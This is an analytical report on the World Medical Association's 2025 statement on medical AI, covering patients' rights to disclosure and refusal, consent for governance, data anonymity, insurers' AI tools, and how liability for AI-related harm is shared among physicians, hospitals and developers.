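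Whether AI should be allowed to decide alone also depends on whether it is approving or refusing care. A Texas law of 2025 bars insurers from using AI to decide, even partly, that care is unnecessary or inappropriate, as Pierce reports. A qualified person must make that decision, but the ban does not cover approvals. The AMA wants similar protection elsewhere. In a survey reported in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), 61% of physicians were concerned that AI was increasing refusals. In clinical care, however, an approval can be the more dangerous decision, because renewing the wrong drug may do more harm than sending the patient to a doctor.

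Doctronic's main evidence so far is how often physicians agree with its AI. This can show that the AI behaves much like a physician, but it cannot show that the AI is better, because every disagreement counts against it. Patients' outcomes would be more informative, but serious harm from a prescription renewal is probably rare, so a trial has to be large. If 250 patients had no serious harm in the first phase, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients with no serious harm.

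The dispute over monitoring is partly about who can be trusted to find problems. Doctronic's own physicians produced the first results, the state that approved the pilot is overseeing the independent review, and the Medical Board represents a profession that the AI might partly replace. The AMA wants the FDA to oversee generative AI products according to their risk. It has also asked for audits of insurers' AI at least once a year and after any important change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. Similar audits would suit an AI prescriber just as well, especially once physicians stop reviewing every renewal.

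## What could patients refuse, and how would data be protected?

Patients in Utah's pilot go to the AI themselves, so they know they are using it. In a hospital, an AI system may sort a patient's scans, draft the visit notes or flag a risk without the patient knowing. The 2025 statement gives such patients a list of rights, but it qualifies several of the most important ones and leaves most of the details to institutions.

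| Patient's right or protection | Qualifier | What the institution can decide |
|---|---|---|
| To learn what role AI plays in their care | "Where possible" | Which uses to mention |
| To learn about AI's limits and possible errors | None | When and in how much detail |
| To have an explanation of how AI contributes | Tailored to the patient's needs and preferences | What the patient needs |
| To refuse AI and have a human-only assessment | "Where feasible" | Whether to keep enough staff for it |
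| To dispute a recommendation and seek redress | None | Who hears the dispute and what redress is "appropriate" |
| To request removal of data | "Where feasible and legally permissible" | How far removal goes |
| Protection for people with reduced decision-making capacity | None | Which "tailored" procedure to use |

The first two rights differ in strength. The World Medical Association (WMA) says patients "must be informed" about the limits of AI systems, but requires telling them about AI's role in their own care only "where possible". A hospital could therefore give every patient a leaflet on the general weaknesses of AI and never say which of their results involved it. "Where possible" is also an odd condition, because telling a patient is nearly always possible. The WMA probably meant "where practical", since it wants disclosure to add no paperwork.

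The statement gives patients an unqualified right to dispute a recommendation, but it sets no procedure or deadline. The right also depends on disclosure, because patients can't dispute an AI recommendation if they don't know AI made it.

A patient's data is hard to remove once a developer has trained a system on it. A hospital can delete the patient's record from the training data, but the record has already helped to set the system's internal numbers, and deleting it doesn't change them. Removing its influence completely could mean retraining the system, which few developers would consider feasible for one patient.

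For people with reduced decision-making capacity, the WMA calls for "tailored consent or governance procedures". It does not say who speaks for a patient who cannot decide, or whether staff should still ask a patient who understands part of the question. *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, a study of AI in medication reviews, shows why one procedure would not suit everyone. Some participants wanted their doctor to explain what the software showed. Others did not expect to understand the software and trusted Britain's National Health Service to have tested it.

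### What do patients want to know?

Most Americans want to know when AI is involved in their care. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, 72% of whom thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them. The share who wanted to know varied with the task:

- 81% for analysing scans or making a diagnosis
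- 72% for taking notes during an appointment
- 64% for ordering prescription refills
- 56% for scheduling appointments

Only 16% of respondents said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. Providers seem to tell patients little about their use of AI. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, 9% of adults aged 50 and over say a provider has ever explained that AI was part of their care, although 81% of physicians in a 2026 survey used it in their work.

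Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* reports a survey of 1,000 US adults from November 2025. In it, 54% wanted to be asked for permission each time their health system used AI for clinical purposes, 32% wanted only to be notified, and 14% wanted neither.

Surveys may exaggerate how much patients want to be told about AI use, because respondents can say yes to more information without giving anything up. Views in interviews are more mixed. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the physician to a plumber, whose choice of tools doesn't concern the customer. Another wanted to know if AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

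In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates generally favoured telling patients when AI is used, while physicians feared that this would overwhelm patients and add paperwork. One participant asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. The comparison is fair for software that tidies up a letter, but much weaker for software that suggests a diagnosis.

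*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* offers a better test than "where possible". It recommends that clinicians tell patients when AI meaningfully influences diagnosis, prognosis, treatment or counselling, when a chatbot interacts with them directly, or when their data will be used for purposes beyond ordinary care. Some laws already go further than the WMA. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. A 2025 Italian law requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

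### Does disclosure reduce trust?

The WMA expects openness about AI to strengthen trust between patients and physicians. Experiments suggest that it can do the opposite, at least at first. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. People whose version mentioned that the doctor used AI rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66, depending on what the AI was used for. Even using AI for administration lowered the ratings. The effects were small, though, and the doctor had no chance to explain the use of AI, as participants saw only an advertisement.

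How the physician uses AI can also affect patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in the images, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 with highlighting alone and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis, although people were about equally willing to follow the advice.

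A second experiment with 570 people found the same difference when the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the physician examined the images first. In the trials discussed earlier, AI helped physicians whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. A physician who examines the images first, and tells the patient so, may therefore keep the patient's trust without giving up much accuracy.

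Telling patients more can also change whether they consent. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied software that records visits and drafts the notes at NYU Langone, a health system in New York. Of 103 patients, 84 agreed to its use after a brief description, but only 57 agreed when the description also covered the AI's features, data storage and the company's involvement. At least 27 patients had therefore agreed to something they would not accept once they knew more. The patients were mostly young and well educated and took part through a paid research app, so the numbers may differ elsewhere.

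The result points to a problem with the WMA's wording. A hospital that has bought recording software wants patients to agree to being recorded, and the statement largely lets the same hospital decide how much it is possible to tell them.

### When is refusal feasible?

Healthcare Dive reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI in 2024. A patient who wants to avoid it may have no other hospital to go to. The WMA grants a right to human-only assessment where feasible, but feasibility depends partly on what the hospital has already bought and whom it has kept on staff.

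A breast screening programme can let a minority of women refuse AI if it plans for the extra readings. In the Swedish trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. With the same reduction, a programme screening 10,000 women would need about 11,200 readings instead of 20,000. If 1,000 women refused AI and two radiologists read each of their mammograms, the total would rise to about 12,080, which is still about 40% fewer than without AI. But if the programme had already cut its staff to the minimum, it might be unable to offer that choice.

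The WMA also says nothing about what happens to patients who refuse. A hospital could make them wait six months for a human-only assessment and still claim to have respected their right to refuse. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* is more protective, and would have clinicians respect a refusal whenever a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care. A human-only assessment may still be less accurate, which no hospital can prevent, and patients need to know this before they choose.

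### Consent for governance

Where it is impractical for patients to fully understand the technology, the WMA allows "consent for governance", in which they trust physicians, institutions and regulators to look after their interests. The idea was already familiar in the ethics of biobanks, which store blood and tissue for future research. Donors can't consent to a study that nobody has planned yet, so many biobanks ask for broad consent instead. *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance* (Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord, 2015) used the same phrase to describe that arrangement.

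*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes a model in which donors agree to an outline of the research aims and to oversight by a committee, which should include participants. Donors give up control over each project and trust the people who govern the biobank. The model's defenders argue that this counts as consent only if donors deliberate about the choice and do not merely receive information.

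There is a good case for something similar in medicine. Patients accept an anaesthetic without understanding its chemistry, and they would sign a long technical form about AI without understanding much of it. Good governance can also find problems that no patient could discover by reading a form, such as an algorithm that underestimates illness in Black patients. Some people, like those who trusted the National Health Service, would rather rely on an institution than study the software.

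The main objection is that this replaces consent with trust. Patients who trust a hospital to govern AI have not agreed to let a particular system influence a particular decision about them. *Better governance starts with better words* similarly argues that, in tissue research, joining one trial is a fundamentally different decision from letting an institution govern one's tissue or data for unspecified purposes. It concludes that consent is appropriate only if the governance is sound, and that donors need continuing involvement. *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* also argues that valid consent at donation is not enough to respect a donor's autonomy.

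The WMA borrowed the idea without its main safeguards. A biobank donor makes a separate decision to join and can usually decline without any effect on treatment, whereas someone with a broken hip cannot easily leave a hospital that uses AI. The statement calls for "participatory governance with physician input" but does not specify a role for patients. *Organoid biobanking* notes that some commentators defend less demanding consent because the risks to donors are so low, but a patient can die from a wrong diagnosis. The public also seems to see a difference, since University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* cites research in which people wanted to be notified about AI more than about the use of biological samples or health information.

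The condition for using this kind of consent is also too easy to meet, because full technical comprehension is impractical for almost every patient and AI system. A hospital could therefore apply the exception almost everywhere. But informed consent has never required full technical comprehension. A patient can understand that software will read a scan, that it sometimes misses cancers and that a radiologist will check the result, without knowing how the software works. The most sensible reading is that patients may leave the technical questions to others but must still be told about the purpose, risks and alternatives. The WMA's wording allows this reading, since it says informed consent may "extend to" consent for governance.

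*The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* describes two other options, "dynamic consent", in which people review projects and change their preferences over time, and "meta-consent", in which they choose how they want to be asked. A hospital could use either to let a patient accept AI-written notes, for example, but refuse to let the software company train on the recordings. Dynamic consent depends on digital access and literacy, so a hospital would need another method for patients who lack them.

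### "Anonymous and non-traceable"

If AI is so deeply built into a hospital's systems that a patient cannot refuse it, the WMA says safeguards must ensure that the patient's data "remain anonymous and non-traceable". This may reassure patients who don't want a company to hold their medical history, but it doesn't help those who think the software will make a mistake or who want a person to judge their case.

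The clause is also nearly impossible to follow during treatment. If software finds a tumour on a scan, the hospital has to know whose scan it was. The hospital could send the scan to the company under a code instead of a name, but it would keep the key, so the data would still be traceable. Full anonymity is realistic only for later uses, such as training a new system.

Even then, it conflicts with other parts of the statement. A hospital cannot remove a patient's data if it cannot tell which data are theirs. If it discovers that its software has missed cancers for six months, it has to trace the patients to call them back. Patients who could not refuse AI would probably be better off with traceable data, strict limits on access and a quick way to get a human opinion.

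Anonymity is hard to guarantee. In the 2019 statement, the World Medical Association warned that machine-learning algorithms can pick out a person from a large data set with "as few as three data points". It gave no source for the figure and did not say which three it meant, although the risk depends heavily on which they are. Sex, blood group and year of birth would usually match many people, while sex, full date of birth and postal district would match far fewer. Suppose a district has 20,000 residents, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,400 combinations of sex and date of birth, so around 71% of residents would share theirs with nobody else in the district. Anyone with a list of residents' names and birth dates could then attach names to most of the supposedly anonymous records.

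Hospitals can reduce this risk by replacing dates with years and districts with regions, but this makes the data less useful for research. Recordings of visits are harder to protect because patients mention jobs, relatives and places, and the voice itself can identify them. In 2019 the WMA concluded that medicine needed new models of consent and data stewardship. The 2025 statement offers one such model, consent for governance. However, anonymity is least reliable for patients who wanted to refuse but could not, and who therefore need it most.

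### Insurers' use of AI

The right to dispute AI recommendations also covers recommendations from insurers' software. Some programs compare a doctor's request with the insurer's coverage rules, approve the simple cases and send the rest to staff. Others predict how much care a patient will need.

One tool of the second kind, nH Predict, led to a well-known lawsuit. It belongs to a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth and estimates how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. A forecast that is accurate on average can still be a bad cutoff for coverage. If half of similar patients recovered within 17 days and an insurer stopped paying on day 17, the other half would lose coverage too early.

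In November 2023, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients' families accused UnitedHealth of using a tool called nH Predict to override doctors and cut off care. UnitedHealth replied that the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the accusation was true. The contract claim relied on insurance documents that promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. This promise gave the families something specific to enforce, which the WMA's clause does not provide.

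Some laws apply before care is refused. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, so software cannot refuse it alone. The Texas law discussed earlier has a similar aim. Such laws spare sick people some of the work of an appeal. But reviewers could undermine these laws too by rushing to approve the software's recommendations, so regulators would need to check how long reviews take and how often patients win on appeal.

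The WMA's rule might require a physician here too, because an insurer's refusal to pay often determines what treatment a patient gets. The statement does not say whether that physician could work for the insurer. Ashok Philip came closer to a clear rule in his Porto speech, printed in the WMA's journal. He said insurers' first impulse must not be to deny care that departs from guidelines, and that anyone who queries a treatment must be "a suitably qualified doctor", a demand that would apply equally well to software.

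### Data about clinicians

The statement's limits on the use of clinicians' data, described earlier, are more exact than most of its rules for patients. Software that writes visit notes, for example, inevitably records the clinician as well as the patient, so a hospital would have to tell physicians in advance what the software collects, how it will analyse the data and who will have access. The hospital could then use the recordings to write notes, because that is direct patient care. It would also need physicians' explicit agreement to study the recordings for ways to improve how they explain treatments. It could not use the recordings to set unrealistic quotas for the length of visits.

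Some clinicians at NYU Langone had the kind of worries these rules address. Many of the 18 whom Lawrence and colleagues studied were unsure how the company stored or secured the data. One became uncomfortable after learning that the company would keep the data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the product. Others feared that a recording of a complaint they had failed to follow up could later be used against them in court.

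That last worry involves a conflict between clinicians' and patients' rights. If a physician ignored a symptom, the recording may be the patient's best evidence. The WMA promises patients redress but also bars repurposing clinicians' data to penalise clinicians, and it does not say which takes priority. In practice, a court would decide under its own law, regardless of the statement.

In the same study, 59% of patients did not want the software company to have their data, and about 41% said they would be more guarded when discussing sexual health. If a patient holds back something important, the physician may give worse care, even if the note is perfect. The WMA applies the clinicians' safeguards to patient data too, so a hospital that follows the statement should need both the patient and the physician to agree before it shares a recording for other purposes.

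### The revision of the Declaration of Taipei

The AI statement uses the Declaration of Taipei as its standard for all identifiable patient information that AI systems use or generate. Much of that information exists only to treat one patient, but according to the WMA's *Declaration of Taipei* page, the declaration covers any use of health databases "excluding individual treatment". A hospital therefore has to guess how rules written for databases apply to a single scan.

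The WMA began revising the declaration in April 2025. In its activity report for the Council's April 2026 session, the WMA (2026) explained that AI and large-scale data analysis are breaking down the distinctions between care, research and public health, and extending into commercial products. For example, a hospital might record a visit to write a note, and a company might later use the recording to build a commercial product.

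Four expert meetings have taken place so far. The WMA (2025) programme for the first, held in Taipei in December 2025, listed generative AI among the new challenges. The second was in São Paulo in March 2026. According to the WMA's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026), the third, in Vatican City in June, focused on fairness, including the absence of marginalised groups from research and the sharing of its benefits.

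The fourth meeting, in Oslo in September, was the most relevant to consent in governance. The programme was subtitled "The tension between consent, the common good and trust in public authorities" (WMA, 2026). Speakers were to discuss how Nordic countries justify their extensive use of health registries, and which safeguards could work beyond consent. Another session covered opt-outs and the European Health Data Space, the European Union's system for sharing health data.

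The current declaration requires voluntary consent from people able to give it, but already allows exceptions. Authorities may waive consent during a serious and immediate threat to public health if anonymous data would not be enough. The WMA also accepts other procedures under a democratically adopted national law that respects human rights, if strict data protection rules apply.

The WMA has not yet adopted a new text and still plans open consultations. If the revision relies more on governance and less on individual consent, hospitals could find it easier to comply with the AI statement's data clause. If it instead requires more specific consent for commercial uses or AI training, many of their existing agreements with software companies may not meet that requirement.

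## Who answers for harm when AI was involved?

The 2025 statement gives patients a right to seek redress for a wrong AI recommendation but does not specify who must provide it. The World Medical Association (WMA) writes in the clause on accountability that final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis, indication and therapy "must always lie with the physician". But in the clause on liability, it wants accountability to be "shared and proportional" among developers, physicians and healthcare organisations, and not to default to a single actor.

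The accountability clause partly addresses the problem. Immediately after giving the physician final responsibility, the WMA says the spread of AI requires "clearly distributed accountability", with regulators and researchers among those who should share it. The liability clause names neither group, so a regulator that approved a bad tool would have some responsibility but no stated liability.

### Moral, professional and legal responsibility

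One way to reconcile the clauses is to read them as covering different kinds of responsibility. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which depends on what a person knew and could control. Professional responsibility comes from the duties of an occupation, and a licensing board can discipline a physician who neglects them even if no patient is hurt. Legal liability determines who must pay compensation. It doesn't always require blame, since a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took great care in making it.

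On this reading, the physician has final professional responsibility and cannot tell a patient that the computer made the decision, but a court may still divide the cost of a mistake among several parties. According to Law360, guidance from the US Federation of State Medical Boards similarly makes clinicians responsible for the accuracy of their conclusions, whatever tool they used. Their duties also continue if they reject the AI's recommendation.

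The distinction removes much of the conflict but not all of it. The WMA uses "accountability" in both clauses, so a reader has to guess that it means something different in each. Professional duties also influence legal ones. When courts decide whether a physician was negligent, they usually ask what a competent colleague would have done, and expert witnesses often cite professional standards in answering. A developer's lawyer could therefore quote the physician-in-the-loop rule to argue that the mistake was the physician's.

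*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the software developer liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The WMA also gives physicians the final decision, and although it does this to protect patients, developers could use the arrangement to avoid liability. The WMA could reduce this risk by adding that a physician's final clinical responsibility does not settle who is legally liable.

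### The wording of 2019

The 2019 statement was much clearer about who should pay. The World Medical Association said in it that developers and those who mandate the use of AI "must be accountable and liable" for harm from malfunctions or inaccurate output. It reasoned that developers usually know the most about a system's risks and are best placed to reduce them. This argument is familiar in the economics of law. If whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply has to pay for it, they have a reason to prevent it.

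The phrase about inaccurate output was the problem. Suppose a tool finds 90% of lung nodules and its developer says so. Read literally, the 2019 wording would make the developer liable whenever missing one of the other 10% led to harm, even if radiologists working alone would have missed more. The wording also did not cover hospitals that installed a good tool badly, unless they had made its use compulsory.

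The 2025 wording deals better with hospitals but gives no guidance on how to divide liability. It is also less favourable to physicians, which is surprising because their own associations wrote it. In 2019 the WMA named two other groups as liable and did not mention physicians, but in 2025 it listed physicians among the liable parties and also gave them final responsibility.

### A missed lung nodule

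Suppose a 60-year-old woman has a chest X-ray in March because of a cough. The hospital's software for marking suspicious spots marks nothing, and a radiologist signs the report as normal. A year later she has advanced lung cancer, and the March image turns out to show a small nodule partly hidden behind the heart. Two months before the X-ray, the developer had released an update that was better at finding nodules in that position, but the hospital had postponed it until summer because its technicians were busy.

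Under the WMA's statement, the normal report is the radiologist's diagnosis, so the radiologist bears final responsibility for it. How much blame the radiologist deserves is a separate question. Automation bias may have contributed, and the radiologist may not have known that an update was waiting.

The hospital seems to have broken a rule, because the WMA says regular updates "must be implemented". But the WMA sets no deadline and also expects hospitals to use only validated tools. The hospital could easily defend spending two months testing the new version. A shortage of technicians is a weaker excuse, particularly if the hospital kept using the old version without warning its radiologists.

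The WMA asks developers for transparency, so the wording of the January notice matters. "Improved performance" would tell a hospital very little, whereas a plain warning that the old version often missed nodules behind the heart would have given it a reason to act quickly. The statement divides accountability by each party's role in design, deployment and use, which here correspond to the developer, the hospital and the radiologist, but it doesn't specify how to weigh their shares of responsibility.

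### What would a court ask?

In a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that someone who owed her a duty of care fell below the required standard and that this caused her harm. Missing a nodule is not automatically negligent; the court would ask whether a competent radiologist who did not know about the later cancer would have seen it. The software's failure to flag the nodule would probably be a poor defence, since the radiologist's job was to read the whole image.

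For the hospital, the court would ask whether the delay was reasonable and whether it made a difference. The second question is unusually easy to test when AI is involved, because an expert can run the March X-ray through both versions, provided somebody kept a copy of the old one. If the new version also misses the nodule, the delay did no harm, however careless it was. If the new version marks it, the patient still has to show that the radiologist would probably have acted on the mark.

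She would also have to show that a diagnosis in March would have changed the outcome. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing cancer had reduced a patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have survived long term even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance, so the same facts could produce a different result there.

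Product liability concerns the software itself. The patient would have to show that it was defective, and one miss doesn't prove that, because even a good tool misses some nodules. She would have a better case if the developer knew that the tool was bad at finding nodules behind the heart and gave no warning. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Under their "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a drug or medical device normally has to warn the physician, not the patient. That rule would be hard to apply if a warning reached the hospital's IT department but never the radiologists.

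Suppose the court awards the patient $1 million and assigns 30% of the responsibility to the radiologist, 30% to the hospital and 40% to the developer. Who pays depends on the local rules and on the contracts between the parties. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that party must then recover the others' shares from them.

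| Situation | Radiologist pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, all can pay | $300,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability, developer bankrupt | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several liability, developer bankrupt, others split the gap equally | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability, hospital has agreed to cover the developer's costs | $300,000 | $700,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

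The WMA's phrase "shared and proportional" sounds most like several liability, which is fairest to the defendants but can leave the patient without full compensation. The last row shows how an indemnification clause, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses, can undo a court's division of responsibility. Hospitals seek indemnity from AI vendors too, and vendors may resist broad terms, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*.

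A hospital that adapts the software to its own patients may take on more of the risk. *AI Governance in Health Care*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, warns that emerging legal frameworks may treat organisations that "substantially modify" an AI system as developers. Such organisations could be jointly and severally liable with the original developer if both contributed to the harm.

### The European Union's new rules

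The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, explicitly defines software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Tools that hospitals already use generally remain under the 1985 directive, which was not written with software in mind.

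The patient must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but she need not prove that the developer was careless. If she has a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided she shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules could matter a great deal for systems whose developers struggle to explain an output.

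Under the directive, a developer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, but not for a customer's failure to install one that it did supply. If the nodule case arose under the directive, the developer would therefore not be liable for the hospital's delay in installing the update. But if the old version was already defective when it went on sale, the developer would remain liable for that defect, and the hospital's delay would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. The developer could try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

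National law still governs claims against the radiologist or the hospital for poor care. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, partly through access to evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

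This changed less for physicians than one might expect. The proposal's explanatory text said it did not need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The nodule case would probably have fallen outside the proposal because a radiologist signed the report. The loss is greater for patients harmed by autonomous medical AI, because no human made the decision and it is harder to trace the injury to a fault.

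### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA) made its own proposal on 29 October 2026. Its announcement calls for "clear accountability to protect patients". *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the proposal as building on the AMA's recent guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI. The proposal is a policy brief, so it does not bind courts or companies.

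The AMA's framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These parts of the framework are close to the WMA's idea of shared accountability.

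Two weeks later the AMA went further and, as Bettelheim reports, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The insurance would help in the case of the bankrupt developer in the table. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA would hold hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors that result. This revives much of the 2019 wording on mandates that the WMA dropped.

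The November policy could leave some patients with nobody to sue. Suppose the software in the nodule case worked as advertised and the hospital had good reasons to postpone the update, but the radiologist missed something a competent colleague would have seen. If the law shielded the radiologist for using the software as intended, the patient would lose her only good claim. The phrase "as intended" could also give physicians very little protection. A developer might instruct physicians to check every image independently, then argue that any radiologist who missed a nodule had not followed the instructions.

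### Does the physician absorb the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the main worry after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that a person with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers.

There are good reasons to fear this in medicine. In one of the AMA's examples, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check what went into it. Legal and medical experts also told Bettelheim that a system might misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing. Carefully reviewing the final output would not reveal either problem.

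Physicians may also have little say over the tool. *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (Silvertooth, 2026), a physician's opinion piece, opens with a click on "I agree" to accept a software update. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is asking the US Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If hospitals and AdvaMed both got what they want, the physician could be the only person clearly assigned to catch errors.

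Responsibility for discrimination is harder to assign. According to the American Medical Association, a US federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. But a physician who reviews cases one at a time can rarely see such bias, so what counts as reasonable should depend heavily on the data the developer and hospital have shared.

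The reply is that sharing responsibility among many parties may be worse, because each can blame another, and a sick patient has to sue a hospital, a developer and perhaps a cloud company to learn what happened. The patient has met the physician, who usually has insurance. Liability also gives physicians a reason to check the AI's output, and without it their review would probably be worth less.

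Physicians' organisations face a further difficulty because they ask for both final authority over AI and protection from its mistakes. It is hard to justify excluding pharmacists and nurses from the final decision by citing physicians' responsibility if physicians are not held responsible when something goes wrong.

The two positions are compatible if each party is liable for what it controls. The radiologist would answer for a nodule that a competent reader should have seen, the hospital for how it handled the update, and the developer for flaws it built in or concealed. The WMA's liability clause describes roughly this arrangement. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are already concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do, although the Alabama case had the opposite result. The clause on final responsibility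 would fit this arrangement better if the WMA limited it to what the physician could reasonably have known or changed.

### Could a physician be liable for not using AI?

The American Medical Association treats this as an open question, and its brief on state policy lists physicians' possible liability for the "use or non-use" of AI tools. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) explains that the standard of care, or what the law expects of a reasonable physician, may come to include AI.

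Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that the share of US physicians who use AI professionally has more than doubled from 38% in 2023. But the average physician uses it for only 2.3 purposes, which may include paperwork, so the survey does not show that using AI is normal practice for any particular diagnostic task, such as finding lung nodules.

A court can find doctors negligent even when they followed normal practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people of that age. The test was cheap and harmless, and it could have prevented serious loss of sight. Few courts have followed the decision, but a patient could make the same argument against a doctor who didn't use an inexpensive AI tool that reliably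 finds cancers.

Proving that the tool would have helped is harder. The sensitivity figures from the Swedish breast screening trial imply that screening with AI would catch about 26% of the cancers that standard screening misses (6.7 of every 26.2), assuming it also finds every cancer that standard screening finds. For a woman whose cancer went undetected without AI, that average alone is far too low to show that AI would probably have found it. To show that, she would need to have the software read her own mammogram.

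A court could still treat a failure to use AI as negligence, even though the WMA objects to compulsory AI. If insurers and hospitals then advised physicians to use AI to avoid lawsuits, the effect could be close to the mandate the WMA wants to prevent. An explicit exception for clinics that cannot afford the tools would help, as would a rule allowing liability for not using AI only when there is good evidence that it benefits patients like the one harmed.

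The WMA gives patients the right to refuse AI but does not ask anyone to record the conversation in which they refuse. If a woman asks for a human-only reading and the radiologist misses a cancer that the software would have marked, her physician will need to show that she understood this risk when she refused.

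## What must be shown before a tool is used, and checked afterwards?

If the case of the missed lung nodule went to court, the lawyers would ask what the hospital had tested before it started using the software and what it had checked since. The World Medical Association sets requirements for every stage of a tool's life, but it rarely specifies a threshold or a method and often doesn't say who must do the work.

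| Stage | What the 2025 statement demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Physicians take part from the outset | How many, and whether the developer may pay them |
| Validation | Real-world evidence of consistent performance, clinical efficacy and usability before widespread adoption | How accurate a tool must be, which studies count and who runs them |
| Ethics and equity | A rigorous impact assessment before clinical deployment | The method, and which findings should stop a purchase |
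| Workflow | Seamless integration into existing work | Who judges the fit |
| Monitoring | Continuous checks by healthcare institutions | What to measure, and when to switch a tool off |
| Incidents | Power for physicians to report them | Who receives a report and must act on it |
| Audit | Regular reviews of regulators and their processes, including bias audits | Who audits the tool itself |

The WMA could hardly have set one accuracy figure for every tool, since a miss rate that is tolerable for acne would be terrible for sepsis. It could more easily have named the responsible bodies. The audit clause is the strangest because, read literally, it covers "regulatory processes and bodies", and the statement mentions external audits elsewhere only for data safeguards. No clause plainly requires an independent audit of how well a tool performs, although the WMA probably intended one, because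 a bias audit makes more sense for software than for a regulator.

The timing is more sensible, because the WMA wants validation before "widespread adoption", which allows a pilot first. A hospital could begin with a silent trial, in which the software runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. Researchers then compare that output with what happened to the patients, at no risk to them.

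A silent trial can't test whether a tool fits the way clinic staff work. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed Google's software for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes. The software rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs from the first six months, often because the rooms were not dark enough. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. The nurses could have warned the developers about the lighting, but the WMA's clauses on design mention only physicians.

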